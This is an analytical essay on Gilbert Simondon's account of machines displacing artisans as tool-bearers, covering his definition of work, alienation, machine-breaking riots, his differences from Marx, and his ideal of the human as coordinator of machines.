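# Gilbert Simondon on automation, labor and the worker displaced as bearer of tools

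## Simondon's book and the claim that artisans did the job of machines

Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) was a French philosopher of technology and of individuation, the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. He taught physics and other subjects at a lycée in Tours from 1948 to 1955, and later taught psychology at Poitiers and the Sorbonne, according to the chronology in *Formation sur Gilbert Simondon (1re journée)* by Crevoisier and Widmaier (2023). He defended two doctoral theses in 1958. Jean Hyppolite directed the main one, on individuation, and the philosopher of science Georges Canguilhem directed the complementary one, *Du mode d'existence des objets techniques*, which Aubier published the same year. The full English translation, by Cécile Malaspina and John Rogove, dates from 2017. Monoskop's *Gilbert Simondon* also lists an earlier one by Ninian Mellamphy, from 1980.

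Simondon wanted to correct what he saw as educated people's prejudice against machines. In the Introduction to *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958, in Mellamphy's version), he complains that culture grants meaning to works of art but only a use to machines. It regards a machine as a mere assembly of matter, yet also fears it as a robot with hostile intentions. He blames both attitudes on ignorance of what machines are, and he thinks this ignorance is the main cause of alienation in the modern world. He classifies machines by how they developed and how they function rather than by their uses. A spring-driven engine, for example, has more in common with a crossbow than with a steam engine, although people call both of them engines. Académie de La Réunion's *L'essence de la machine, de Simondon à Deleuze* (2010) names two contemporaries as his main points of reference, Lafitte,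 who published a book on the science of machines in 1932, and Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

### Elements, individuals and ensembles

Simondon divides technical reality into three levels. A technical element, such as a blade or a spring, is a part or tool that does nothing useful until something carries and directs it. A technical individual carries tools and directs them through a whole operation. A power loom does this, and on Simondon's account a handloom weaver did it earlier. A technical ensemble consists of several machines working together, as in a weaving mill or a laboratory.

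Simondon uses the word "individual" for machines without crediting them with life or personhood. In a note on individuation that Alombert (2024) reprints in *Extraits Simondon 2 pour cours technique*, he ranks the technical being above a tool and below a slave. It has limited autonomy and can be a functional analogue of an individual, but never a true organic one. The weaver and the power loom therefore share a function, since each holds the tools, moves them in the right order and coordinates the operation from start to finish.

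Simondon also uses the levels to outline a rough history, in which better elements came first. Perone (2025), in *Notes on Gilbert Simondon's "On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects"*, cites Simondon's example of gears and screw threads, which eighteenth-century makers cut more accurately than their predecessors. A craftsman with the improved tool kept his old gestures and got better results. Complete machines arrived in the nineteenth century, and Simondon looks to ensembles for the twentieth.

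### The claim, premise by premise

The claim about artisans concerns the middle level. As Simondon tells it in the Introduction, people concentrated all technical individuality in themselves while there were only tools, and the machine then took their place because "man as tool-bearer used to do a machine's job". A tool-bearer (*porteur d'outils*) is a person or machine that carries tools and guides them step by step. Set out as an argument, the claim runs like this:

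1. A technical individual is whatever carries and directs tools.
2. Before industrial machines, only people did this.
3. Machines now do it.
4. So the machine takes a place that people had been filling in its absence.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premises 2 and 3 are historical claims. If all three are true, it follows that people and machines have held the same role one after the other, which is less than Simondon wants to show. A displaced weaver could accept every premise and answer that the loom is now doing a weaver's job. The words "in its absence" imply that people were stand-ins and machines are the rightful holders of the role, but the premises don't support that ranking. Simondon needs a further premise, roughly that people who guided tools by hand were making up for something the technical object lacked. He comes closest to supplying it in his account of work.

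### What Simondon means by work

On pp. 241–242 of the 1958 edition, Simondon treats work as one part of the larger field of technical operation, whereas most people would class technology under work, as the equipment that workers use. He says there is work only when a person must lend their own organism as a tool-bearer, following the operation with body and mind, gesture by gesture. This happens when people cannot entrust a technical object with mediating between the human species and nature, and have to do it themselves. "Mediating" here means bringing a human purpose and a natural material together, as a weaver does when making cloth from wool.

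A machine functions but never works in this sense. Simondon describes functioning as an ordered set of operations (p. 244), so "job" in Mellamphy's sentence must mean a function. When a power loom replaces a weaver, the weaver's work ceases to exist rather than passing to the loom.

Simondon also thinks that work hides the technical process from the worker, who focuses on bringing the material and the intended form together and pays little attention to how they combine. On p. 243 he goes further, saying that the worker only prepares this process, which then completes itself. Touchet, in *L'objet technique et le travail*, gives the example of a mold, where the form stays outside the material, in the worker's head, until the two become one thing. Touchet concludes that work is necessary because the technical process is still incomplete. This is an undeveloped version of the missing premise,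 though the psychology behind it is doubtful. A potter who feels the clay begin to slump and eases the pressure is paying attention to the process that work supposedly hides.

Simondon's definition of work also depends on which machines exist, because it counts an activity as work only if people *cannot* entrust it to a technical object. Many English handloom weavers carried on with the same gestures for decades after power looms were running in nearby mills. Simondon would presumably say they were still working, even though a machine could have done the weaving, since a weaver who owns no power loom cannot entrust anything to one. But then "cannot" covers poverty as well as the state of engineering, and the definition is no longer purely technical.

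### A handloom and a power loom

A weaver at a plain handloom repeats one short cycle all day. She presses a treadle, which raises half of the lengthwise threads (the warp) and opens a gap. She throws the shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread (the weft), through the gap and catches it on the far side. She swings the reed, a comb-like frame, to beat the new thread against the finished cloth. Then she presses the other treadle and sends the shuttle back.

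The weaver's muscles supply the energy, and her hands and eyes guide the shuttle and set the force of each beat. She also corrects errors. When a warp thread snaps, she stops and knots it, and when the edge of the cloth begins to draw in, she leaves the weft a little slacker. In Simondon's vocabulary, the shuttle and the reed are technical elements, the weaver is the technical individual, and she is working in the full sense. But the loom bears some of the tools for her, since its frame holds the reed and keeps the warp taut, which leaves her free to direct the work.

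On a power loom, a water wheel or steam engine supplies the energy through shafts and belts. Cams and cranks raise the warp, drive the shuttle across and swing the reed in an order built into the machine. Correction was mechanized more slowly. Attendants on early power looms had to notice broken threads themselves. Builders later added the weft fork, a light lever that the weft tilts at each pass. If the thread is missing, the fork trips a mechanism that stops the loom, but a person still has to tie the knot.

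Simondon's claim depends on whether a person or a machine guides the tools. According to Perone, he distinguishes the steam engine, which replaced animals, from the automatic loom, which bears tools as people had. A weaver who guided every throw of the shuttle would still be a tool-bearer even if an engine turned the shaft. When cams do the guiding, she bears tools, and so works by the 1958 definition, only for a few seconds at a time, at tasks the builder has not yet mechanized.

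### Three awkward cases

Water-powered mills count against premise 2. They turned millstones long before the industrial period, and medieval builders also used them to lift fulling hammers, which pound woolen cloth to thicken it. In many grain mills, a rod called the damsel rotated with the upper stone and knocked against the feed chute, so that a faster stone shook down more grain. The river supplied the energy, the gearing guided the stone, and the damsel adjusted the feed without anyone's help. Simondon could reply that a mill is an engine, a substitute for the donkey, in line with his view of steam. That reply works for the wheel but not for the hammers, which are tools. He would do better to drop the claim that the pre-industrial age had only tools, and narrow the premise to weaving, smithing, joinery and the many other crafts in which only people guided the tools. The narrower premise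 still supports his argument, because the displaced workers it concerns came from such crafts.

Premise 1 is also too strong. Perone counts the steam engine among Simondon's technical individuals, although it carries no tools, and ties individuation to a machine's relationship with its surroundings, as when a turbine runs in flowing water. On that reading, anything that carries and directs tools is a technical individual, but a technical individual need not carry any. The argument still works with this weaker premise.

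The Jacquard loom raises a different difficulty. A Jacquard head sits above the loom and selects which warp threads rise. A chain of punched cards passes through it, one card for each throw of the shuttle. Where a card has a hole, a needle slips through and its hook stays in position to lift certain threads; where the card is solid, it pushes the needle back and the hook misses the lift. On a handloom fitted with this device, the weaver still works the treadle, throws the shuttle and beats the weft, and so is still a tool-bearer by any test that Simondon gives. The cards replaced the drawboy, an assistant who pulled cords to raise the right threads for each line of the pattern. Perone opens his account of the automatic loom with a photograph of such a handloom, from Spitalfields in London, but a Jacquard handloom is a different case from an automatic loom.

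Premise 1 implies that one party always does both the carrying and the directing, but the Jacquard loom separates them. Simondon could treat the Jacquard head as a clever element in an operation that the weaver still coordinates. That seems right, but it means that machines took over the artisan's role function by function, and there may be no moment at which a single "place" passed from artisan to machine.

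Workshops without machines show the same split. A master smith holds the hot iron in tongs and taps the spot where the next blow should fall, and a striker swings the sledgehammer. If a power hammer later replaces the striker, who had been doing the machine's job? Both men lend their bodies to the operation and follow it blow by blow, so both work. But the striker carries the heavy tool and the master directs it, so only the two together satisfy premise 1. A master who instead runs a shop of ten journeymen, giving orders and settling how their tasks fit together, bears no tools. His position already resembles the coordinating one that Simondon recommends for people among machines, but he can hold it only because the journeymen bear the tools.

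### Whose job was it?

The claim that artisans did "a machine's job" might describe what happened, or it might assume what Simondon set out to show. The phrase is strange as history, because human beings and their ancestors had been using stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built a loom. But Simondon plainly means more than history. In a passage from the back matter of the 2012 French edition (pp. 362–363), which Crevoisier and Widmaier place first in their selection, he denies that bearing tools is the true nature of human beings. He locates that nature in inventing technical objects and making machines compatible with one another. If this is why he calls tool-bearing a machine's job, his argument is circular, because it assumes that the role was never properly human, which is the point at issue.

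He could draw a better reason from his theory of how technical objects develop, a process he calls concretization. In an early, "abstract" object, each part serves a single function and the parts interfere with one another. In a later, "concrete" one, the parts support each other and the object needs less help from outside. One of his examples is the X-ray tube. The older Crookes tube needed a little gas to produce electrons, but the same gas then obstructed those electrons on their way to the target. The tube was also unstable and needed valves to let gas back in. Simondon traces its need for frequent adjustment to its "abstract and artisanal character". The Coolidge tube gets its electrons from a heated filament in a high vacuum, so there is no gas to obstruct them or to replenish.

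Whoever adjusted a Crookes tube was making up for something the tube lacked, and an engineer can establish that by examining the tube, without a theory of human nature. Applied to weaving, the reply is that the handloom was an unfinished technical object and the weaver's body completed it. "The machine's job" then means a gap in the workings of a device that a mechanism could fill. Simondon also has a test for such gaps. In the extract that Touchet discusses, he writes that work adheres to the worker, whereas the mediations that people build into technical objects are detachable from whoever made them. Once cams could send a shuttle across the loom without the weaver, it was clear that guiding the shuttle was detachable in this sense.

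This is Simondon's strongest available answer, and it works well for the guiding of the shuttle. But it describes the loom better than the weaver. The operator of an X-ray tube was presumably glad to stop topping up its gas, whereas weaving was a livelihood and a skill, and a list of what the handloom lacked includes neither. Such a list can also be drawn up only afterwards. Simondon says that the Crookes tube potentially contained the Coolidge tube, but nobody in 1700 could have listed which of a weaver's gestures a mechanism would one day perform. In practice, we learn that a task was a machine's job when somebody builds a machine that does it, and the same test would apply to inventing machines or organizing them.

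## Why workers came to resent machines

Simondon argues that the artisans who lost their work to machines resented them because they misunderstood their own role. People had carried and guided tools for so long that they took this for human nature, so they saw a machine that did the same thing as a rival. On p. 80 of the 2017 translation, he describes them as believing that automatic machines had unjustly deprived them of their role. In his view, the machines had not taken a role that was properly theirs, because the artisans had only been filling in for a machine.

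This explanation could be right about how workers felt and still be wrong that the feeling was a mistake. A weaver who saw the power loom as a rival might have been right, since both made the same cloth for the same buyers.

Simondon explains the hostility of educated people differently. In a passage (2012 edition, pp. 9–10) that Crevoisier and Widmaier include in their selection, he compares it to xenophobia, saying that culture rejects the machine as a foreigner and overlooks the human thought that went into making it. But a power loom is hardly foreign to a weaver, who knows what it does because she has done the same work herself.

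Simondon's rough history of technology also places the workers' resentment in the nineteenth century, when machines displaced craftsmen, which the better tools of the eighteenth century had not done. Reigeluth (2017), in *Aliénation, travail et culture technique chez Simondon*, notes that Simondon also discusses the workers who broke looms. If Simondon's explanation is right, they were attacking machines that competed with them for work.

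### Two senses of alienation

Simondon thinks that industrial workers suffered alienation, or estrangement from their own activity, in two senses. The first is economic. Unlike eighteenth-century artisans, who owned their tools, nineteenth-century factory hands did not own the machines. The second, which he calls "physio-psychological" (2017 translation, p. 133), concerns the body and mind. A machine no longer extends the movements of the worker beside it.

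Simondon gives an example from woodworking in his main thesis, on individuation. A joiner pushing a plane can feel whether the shaving is lifting cleanly or the blade has started to run against the grain, and she adjusts her hand. A mechanical saw cuts straight regardless of the grain, and Simondon says that it does violence to the wood. A worker feeding timber into the saw can feel much less of how the blade is meeting the grain.

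Simondon says that bodily alienation affects owners as well as workers, because the machine doesn't extend the owner's body either. Each side also understands only part of the technology, labor its elements and capital its ensembles. In a weaving mill, an attendant can tell a worn shuttle by touch, and the owner knows how many looms one engine will drive, but neither needs to know how the cams time the shuttle against the reed. Neither understands the machine as a technical individual, and combining their knowledge would not give them that understanding. This is why Simondon says that collective ownership can reduce alienation only if it leads people to understand the machine itself (p. 134).

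His division leaves out the workers whom every weaving mill needed to set up, tune and repair its looms. Lancashire mills called them "tacklers". A tackler understood the loom as a whole, yet he worked for wages and owned none of the machinery. Simondon could welcome the tackler as an example of what he wants from everyone. But he would then have to accept that wage labor doesn't by itself keep people from understanding machines, and that somebody in the mill decided that the attendants wouldn't learn what the tackler knew.

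A more serious problem is that if the machine estranges owners and workers alike, bodily alienation can't explain why only the workers broke looms. Reigeluth suggests that owners are alienated without feeling it, because property law and the police let them act through other people's hands, so they never have to face a machine as workers do. That is plausible, but it explains the difference between resentful workers and contented owners by ownership, which Simondon had wanted to look beyond.

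One of Simondon's own examples raises the same problem. In a 1960–61 course quoted by Reigeluth, Simondon describes a housewife who wants a washing machine to take over a hard task that she is afraid of doing badly. He compares the machine to the fairy-tale gnomes who finish the chores overnight. By his account, she should resent the machine, because it has replaced her as the bearer of tools and she doesn't understand it, but she is delighted. One obvious difference between her and the weaver is that nobody paid her to do the laundry.

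### Energy and information

In *Technical Mentality*, an essay from around 1961, Simondon gives a different account of what artisans lost to industry. In a craft, one person supplies both the energy, from their muscles, and the information, from their training and what they perceive as they work. A shoemaker has measured the customer's feet and a saddler knows the horse, and because they also do repairs, they see how their products wear out.

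Industry begins when these two sources separate. People still supply the information but draw the energy from nature. A machine therefore has two distinct inputs, whereas a hand tool mixes them. A sculptor may push the chisel with one hand and guide it with the other, but a single nervous system coordinates both. Glassblowing is a craft while the glassblower's breath expands the bubble, and becomes industrial when a compressor supplies the air.

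The harm comes from how the information is divided, not from the compressor, which a tired glassblower might welcome. Information now enters when someone invents the machine, when someone builds and adjusts it, when an operator learns to use it, and when the operator runs it. Different people usually handle these stages, so each contributes only a small part of what a person can do. This includes the inventor who never builds or operates anything, an unhappy figure whom Simondon treats as the counterpart of the dehumanized worker. He says a craftsman could recognize his equal in industry only if the same person invented, built and operated the machine.

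This is a better explanation than mistaken identity because workers really did lose something. A former handloom weaver who now minds power looms has much less say in how the cloth gets made, and she can miss that without holding any false belief about human nature. Still, Simondon calls a return to craft production an illusion, because modern societies need large quantities of goods, and also temperatures and pressures that nobody could produce with a body and a hand tool.

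The essay draws the line between craft and industry in a different place from the 1958 book. A glassblower who uses compressed air but still turns and shapes the glass by hand is a tool-bearer by the book's definition and an industrial worker by the essay's. Simondon says that metal smelting was industrial in this sense before the industrial age. If so, energy and information were separated long before workers came to resent machines, and the splitting up of the information must explain the resentment.

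### How far Simondon departs from Marx

Simondon concedes a good deal to Karl Marx. On pp. 337–342 of the 2012 edition, he accepts that economic alienation exists, but he suspects that it is one form of a deeper alienation that lies in work itself. Workers know what goes into a machine and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Commanding the machine doesn't help if that means starting a sequence that its builder arranged in advance. Ownership is still part of Simondon's solution, since he says we should look for an economic system in which the person who uses a machine also owns, chooses and maintains it.

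Simondon is less fair about what Marx meant by alienation. According to Reigeluth, he reads Marx's alienation as mainly a matter of who owns the means of production. Fritz (2021), in *Alienation Beyond the Human*, finds four forms of it in Marx's 1844 manuscripts: workers are estranged from what they make, from the activity of making it, from their "species-being" (roughly, what is distinctively human about them) and from other people. The second form, in which the activity comes to feel like somebody else's, is close to what Simondon thought he was adding.

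Marx also wrote about the worker's body. In *Capital*, he writes that a worker who performs one simple operation for life turns his whole body into the automatic organ of that operation, and that the division of labor inside the workshop gives rise to an industrial pathology. Reigeluth quotes both passages against Simondon, and they show that Simondon read Marx too narrowly.

Marx's descriptions also raise a difficulty for Simondon's theory, because they concern workshops that divided up the labor before machines took it over. A man who spends his life sharpening pins on a grindstone feels the metal change under his hands. His body is as much a part of the operation as a joiner's, yet he is still estranged from the work. Dividing a craft into separate tasks can therefore be enough to produce the bodily and mental alienation that Simondon blames on the machine.

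Marx and Simondon still disagree about what causes alienation. As Fritz explains, the Marx of 1844 derives every form of it from the economic fact that the worker faces his product as an alien object. Simondon thinks that bodily and mental alienation also arises apart from any collective relation to the means of production. If the attendants in a weaving mill bought it and shared the profits, but still minded looms that none of them could adjust, Simondon would expect them to remain estranged from the looms. I think most people who have minded a machine would agree with him. A Marxist could answer that the mill still has to compete with others, so the market sets the pace even when the workers own the looms. Competition would explain the pace, but not why the attendants don't understand their own machines.

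Marx and Simondon also disagree about work. Marx calls useful labor a necessity of human life in every form of society. Simondon sees work as what people do when no technical object can do the job for them. In his view, a revolution that only handed the factories to the workers would leave the main source of alienation in place.

### What the machine-breakers broke

Reigeluth objects that Simondon misreads the machine-breakers. They may have been trying to shift a balance of power that was against them, and wrecking an employer's machines was one of the few means they had. On this reading, destroying a machine was a way of using it, and the workers didn't necessarily fear or despise new technology. Reigeluth also accuses Simondon of a somewhat aesthetic attitude that values technical activity over what workers went through.

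The historical evidence largely supports this objection. Eric Hobsbawm's 1952 essay *The Machine Breakers* described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". In 1811 and 1812, for example, the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire smashed stocking frames to put pressure on employers over pay and working practices. Their trade had depended on these frames for two centuries, and a knitter who earned his living on one could hardly regard it as a rival that had robbed him. Hobsbawm accepted that other workers did oppose new labor-saving machines, but found their hostility more selective than earlier historians had assumed.

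The crowds that rioted around Blackburn in 1779 were selective about the machines they destroyed. According to History Cooperative, they destroyed every carding engine, along with machines driven by water or horses. They also destroyed spinning jennies, on which one person could spin many threads at once, but only those with more than 24 spindles. Hobsbawm explained that the rioters spared the smaller jennies because these suited a cottage, whereas larger ones were useful only in a factory.

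Simondon's explanation fits part of this. A water-powered spinning machine carries its own tools, and a hand spinner could well see it as a rival. But the explanation doesn't fit the jennies. A jenny with 20 spindles works the same way as one with 40, with the spinner turning a wheel with one hand and drawing out the thread with a sliding bar in the other. Simondon insists on classifying machines by how they function, so he would have to put both jennies in the same class. The rioters sorted them by where people would use them and, in effect, by who would profit.

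The Blackburn case also counts against Marx. In *Capital* he says that workers needed time and experience before they learned to distinguish machinery from capital's use of it. The Blackburn crowd already drew a practical version of that distinction in 1779, based on the number of spindles.

The dates are also a problem for Simondon. History Cooperative lists attacks on James Hargreaves's jennies from 1767, and riots against the flying shuttle at Trowbridge in 1785 and 1792 and again between 1810 and 1813. Simondon could answer that his argument is about kinds of machine, and that some of the machines he assigns to the nineteenth century arrived early. But that answer doesn't fit the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the shuttle across by jerking a cord. The weaver still supplied the energy, guided the operation and beat the weft, so this was an improved tool of the kind that should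 have left the artisan undisturbed. It also let one weaver make broad cloth that had previously taken two, and the second weaver's loss of work explains the objection without a theory of mistaken identity.

François Jarrige's more recent history of machine-breaking fits Simondon's account better. According to La Vie des idées (2010), a French review journal, older historians had dismissed the riots as a backward refusal of modernity. Jarrige shows that the riots affirmed a culture of work and expressed an ideal of autonomy, which the spread of machinery threatened. This suggests that rioters were defending control over their work as well as their wages, and *Technical Mentality* says the artisan lost something close to that control. But Simondon sees a confusion about human nature where Jarrige sees an ideal. The same review observes that histories of technology long belittled artisans as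 creatures of routine who didn't understand their own work. Simondon's account of the worker who can't see the technical process is uncomfortably close to that view.

### When the community enslaves the machine

Simondon's main doctoral thesis contains a better answer to these objections than mistaken identity. In a passage quoted by Reigeluth (2013 edition, p. 355), Simondon attacks a civilization devoted to output, which constrains people severely despite the civil liberties it appears to leave them. He argues that such a civilization enslaves people and machines at the same time. He tells humanists not to revolt against the machine, because people become slaves to it only when the community has already enslaved it.

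Simondon says on p. 335 of the 2012 edition that people enslave a technical object when they merely use it. They then learn nothing from it, just as they would learn nothing from a book they used as a wedge. He can't mean that this wrongs the machine, because he ranks machines below slaves. In the note on individuation that Alombert reprints, he explains that a slave can revolt, which means adopting new ends, whereas a machine can only malfunction. A mill run only for output enslaves its looms in the sense he gives on p. 335. The manager fixes the speed, keeps the attendants away from the adjustments, and expects them to keep up.

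In the same note, Simondon distinguishes a community, which gives its members fixed functions and resists change, from a society, which can question its own existence. Communities tend to turn people into automata. He adds that people make rather dangerous automata because they may always invent something, while machines are more precise and stable. This suggests a different account of the rivalry between weaver and loom, in which the weaver was bound to lose once the manufacturer wanted an automaton, because a machine makes a better one.

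Reigeluth grants that Simondon's real target is this social order, not the workers or their supposed fear of technology. The reply also fits what happened at Blackburn, where a spinner with a small jenny at home could set her own pace, and the crowd left her machine alone. But accepting the reply means giving up Simondon's original explanation. If the factory really did enslave people, their resentment was not a case of mistaken identity, and the rioters understood their situation about as well as he did. They were also more specific about who was responsible, since Simondon's term "the community" is a vague name for the particular people who paid for the large jennies and kept the profits.

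The reply also doesn't cover people who lost their work altogether. A handloom weaver who has lost her customers is not a slave to the power loom, as its attendant may be, because she doesn't work at one. Even if the mill let its attendants study, adjust and improve every loom, its cloth would still be cheaper than hers.

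## The human as coordinator of machines

Simondon advises people displaced by machines to stop competing with them and take up the role he considers properly human, inventing machines and making them compatible with one another. "Coordinator" is a convenient name for this role. In the passage on human nature that Crevoisier and Widmaier excerpt (2012 edition, pp. 362–363), he adds that such a person stands among the machines, on their level, and makes them compatible more than he governs them.

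Suppose a weaving mill buys faster looms and the yarn starts to snap. The looms run as designed and the spinning frames make the same yarn as before, so neither machine is faulty. A coordinator who understands both has to find a speed, tension or yarn twist that suits them together.

### Automatism and open machines

In the Introduction to the 1958 book, Simondon begins the case for the human as coordinator by attacking automatism, meaning operation along a fixed, predetermined course without human direction. People who idolize machines, Simondon says, rate them by how automatic they are and imagine that more automatism would eventually join them all into a single machine. Simondon considers automatism a fairly low grade of technical perfection, because making a machine automatic means sacrificing many of its possible uses. A music box, for example, plays without help because the pins on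 its cylinder fix every note, so it can't play a different tune. Simondon concludes that industrial automation has economic or social significance rather than technical significance.

He gives an everyday example in the book's first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object* (2017 translation, p. 31). Some carmakers of the 1950s sold power assistance as a refinement even where the driver was strong enough to do without it. Some also boasted about removing the hand crank, a backup for starting the engine. This made starting the car depend entirely on the battery, a complication that the manufacturer advertised as a simplification.

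For Simondon, a better machine keeps a margin of indeterminacy, a part of its operation that the builder leaves open so that outside information can alter it. He calls such a machine open. His example is the calculating machine of his time, which adds automatically, but whose users can also switch its circuits into a great many arrangements. A program selects among these arrangements and so narrows the margin for a given task. The same machine can therefore extract cube roots or translate a simple text with a small vocabulary, whereas a desk machine with gears cut for addition can only add.

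The example also shows that a machine can be both automatic and open. A calculating machine runs its program to the end without anyone directing it, and the operator can later give it a different one. Automatism combines a fixed course with the absence of human direction, and only the fixed course keeps a machine from being put to other uses. Simondon has good reason to say that better machines take in information from outside, but that doesn't show that the information must come from a person.

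Simondon also uses "open" in a sense that has more to do with repair. In a text on the psychosociology of technicity, which Crevoisier and Widmaier also excerpt, he says that a closed object is complete when it goes on sale and can only wear out afterward, while an open one is always partly under construction. A locomotive outlasts a car because its makers design it for periodic overhaul, piece by piece. Openness also depends on the supply of parts, since even a mechanic who fully understands an engine can't mend it without the right ones. Benabdallah and Peek (2024), in a paper on human-computer interaction also called *Technical Mentality*, quote Simondon's condition that the builder must maintain a network of spare parts wherever people use the machine.

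### The conductor and the overseer

Simondon holds that open machines need a person to organize them permanently and interpret between them, as musicians need a conductor. A conductor can direct the players only because he can interpret the piece as they do, and with similar intensity. He sets the tempo, but their playing also changes his decisions, and through him the players influence one another. The coordinator is likewise "among the machines that work with him".

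A coordinator has to understand how each machine works and revise the plan when the machines don't run as expected, whereas an overseer of slaves only gives orders and checks that they are carried out, so he needs to know only what he wants done. Simondon doubts that a worker who tends one machine all day could be a coordinator, because repeating the same gestures blurs any awareness of the machine's structure. Owners and managers see machines in terms of costs and output, and scientists see them as applications of a theoretical law. He proposes instead an "organization engineer", a kind of sociologist or psychologist of machines who lives among them as their responsible and creative conscience.

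Simondon's comparison of the human coordinator to an orchestra conductor is weaker than it looks. Musicians can hear one another and read the score, and some orchestras manage without a conductor, as Persimfans did in Moscow in the 1920s. Although looms and spinning frames can do neither, and so seem to need a coordinator more than musicians do, builders can connect machines so that they exchange signals directly. Simondon himself gives the example of a pilot oscillator whose impulses keep a second oscillator in step. He answers that a person still regulates the margin of indeterminacy so that the two can exchange as much information as possible. That is true when someone sets up the circuit, but it doesn't show that anyone has to stay afterward, as Simondon's permanent organizer is supposed to.

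### Technical activity and technical culture

Simondon's broader term for what people should do with machines is technical activity. For Simondon, this includes using a machine, but also attending to how it functions and maintaining, adjusting and improving it, which continues the activity of the people who invented and built it (2017 translation, p. 255). An attendant who only starts and stops a loom is merely using it, but if she also retimes the shuttle when the yarn changes, she is working on the same problem as its inventor.

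Simondon says that invention isn't work because inventors don't have to put their own bodies between human purposes and nature (p. 252). It is a mental operation on the same level as scientific knowledge, and people can communicate it to one another through the object. Someone who sees why a loom has a weft fork is following the reasoning of the fork's inventor. But to recognize the fork as an invention, and not just a useful thing, she must already have comparable technical ideas (p. 253), which she won't necessarily get from tending a loom.

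Simondon therefore wants everyone to have a technical culture, a general education in how machines work. He thinks schools should teach the basic patterns of causality and regulation as universally as they teach the foundations of literature. A child, in his view, should know what self-regulation and positive feedback are as well as she knows the theorems of mathematics. The governor of a steam engine would make a good lesson in self-regulation. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weights swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. For positive feedback, a teacher could hold a microphone too close to its loudspeaker and let the class hear the howl. According to Benabdallah and Peek, Simondon's 1954 article for an education journal also recommended teaching children to build, repair and maintain machines.

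Simondon also has a political reason. In the Introduction he complains that those in authority still think in terms taken from the crafts and farming of earlier centuries, although, unlike the Roman general Cincinnatus, they haven't just come from the plough. They now govern people together with machines. Bardin (2019), in *Sur la technicité de la philosophie*, explains that Simondon sees culture as a regulatory apparatus for social systems. If so, rulers who know nothing about machines are trying to regulate a system they can't understand.

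### Why a machine couldn't take the role

Simondon does not think people will lose coordination to machines the way they lost tool-bearing. His reason comes from the supplementary note to his main thesis (pp. 345–347), which Alombert reprints. A self-regulating machine works by circular causality, in which a signal representing the gap between the goal and the actual result returns to the controls, which act to reduce it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on at 18 and off at 20. A more elaborate machine can use the results of earlier operations to adjust its own regulation, but it still converges on a goal that somebody gave it. Simondon calls this training, because the machine's behavior becomes more stereotyped and more closely tied to one environment. Learning, in his sense, leaves a living being better able to deal with different environments.

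A person can also change goals. People take in information that doesn't fit the way they think, and when too much of it builds up, they suddenly reorganize themselves around it, which Simondon calls a conversion. A machine never takes in such information, because its structure determines in advance what kind it can acquire. Simondon says machines have questions to resolve but not problems, since in a real problem the person who has to solve it is part of the difficulty. The mill's owner has a problem in this sense if the snapping yarn leads her to wonder whether she should be making cheap cloth at all.

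This argument is about persons and automata in general, so applying it to the coordinator takes a further step. Simondon supplies part of that step on p. 69 of the 2012 edition, where he says that invention needs a power of anticipation found neither in nature nor in existing technical objects. Machines would therefore be unable to make other machines compatible when doing so takes invention, but it often takes much less. A device that slowed the looms whenever breakages rose, for example, would deal with the snapping yarn by closing a gap between a goal and a result, which is what Simondon says self-regulating machines do.

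His early writings on cybernetics add to the difficulty. In a 1953 text that Alombert also reprints, he observes that the calculating machine at the Institut Blaise Pascal reached the same results as a person using decimals. It used binary numbers, which a person could manage only with extreme effort. A machine can thus perform a person's function by a completely different method. By the same reasoning, a machine wouldn't need to undergo a conversion to coordinate other machines, as long as they ended up compatible. Automatic telephone exchanges, for example, used electromechanical switches to make the connections between apparatuses that operators had spent their days making.

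Simondon could reply that this works only where somebody has already specified the function, and that nobody has when the task is to decide what an ensemble is for. That was a strong reply in 1958, when machines that learn were little more than laboratory experiments. But it reserves only the choice of goals for people, and coordinators spend most of their day on other work.

### How many coordinators does an ensemble need?

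Simondon doesn't say how many displaced workers could become coordinators. He pictures one person dealing with several machines, at once or in turn, and the comparison with an orchestra suggests that few coordinators would be needed, since one conductor is enough for eighty players. In a Lancashire weaving mill, the nearest thing to Simondon's coordinator was the tackler, who looked after dozens of looms. Even if every displaced handloom weaver had retrained as a tackler, most would still have been out of work.

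Simondon could reply that technical activity also includes inventing, building and repairing machines, and that a larger network creates more compatibility problems. Both points are fair, but nothing in his account links the number of these jobs to the number that machines eliminate. He offers technical culture to everyone, but the paid post of organization engineer to only a few.

### Who pays and appoints them?

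Simondon answers this only in part, with his hope that the people who use machines will also own them. A joiner could own a lathe, but no single user could own a railway, and ensembles like railways are the ones that need coordinators. A cooperative or a state could own a railway, but somebody would still have to choose the coordinator, and Simondon doesn't say who would.

The omission matters because of Simondon's argument about goals. Unlike a machine, a coordinator hired by the mill's owner to raise output is capable of changing the goal, but she has no authority to do so. If she slows the looms so that the attendants can learn how they work, the owner can replace her with someone who keeps to the target. In practice she adapts the machines to a fixed goal, much as an automaton would.

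Simondon didn't want engineers to rule. He warns in the Introduction that idolizing machines leads to a technocratic desire for unconditional power. Bardin and Carrozzini, in *Organising invention through technical mentality*, see him as trying to transform a technocratic system based on an ethics of productivity, partly through a pedagogy of technics. Such teaching would help the public recognize when an organization engineer's claims were unsound, but they would need some other power to dismiss him.

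### Is supervising any better than carrying tools?

For Simondon, supervising a machine is not enough to make someone its coordinator, because a person who only commands a machine remains outside it. A night-shift operator watching dials in a chemical plant bears no tools, but he isn't a coordinator unless he understands the process and can alter it. Simondon considers coordination better than supervision alone because it continues the activity of invention.

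Much of the job is less inventive than that. Maintenance belongs to technical activity, but a tackler repairing a loom with a spanner is bearing a tool, and so seems to be working in Simondon's sense. Simondon says only that operating on a technical being is "not exactly" work (1958 edition, p. 242). His reason is that a developed machine already combines something human with something natural, so the tackler is dealing with another person's solution to a problem, whereas a joiner deals with a plank. That difference may well make the tackler's job more interesting, but he is still bearing a tool.

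Coordinators also miss the feel of the material that Simondon valued in hand tools, such as the grain a joiner feels through her plane. An organization engineer in a furniture factory may understand every machine on the floor but never learn as much about a piece of oak as the joiner does.

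## How later writers apply the account to automation and AI

Simondon wrote mostly about looms, engines and electronic tubes, but writers on labor soon applied his account to automated factories. Pierre Naville, a Marxist sociologist of work, took a keen interest in it in *Vers l'automatisme social?* (1963), even though Simondon's theory of alienation isn't Marxist. Naville hoped that society and its machines could exist in harmony once people stopped misapplying technology. Simondon's warning that workers can own a machine and still be estranged from it poses a problem for that hope.

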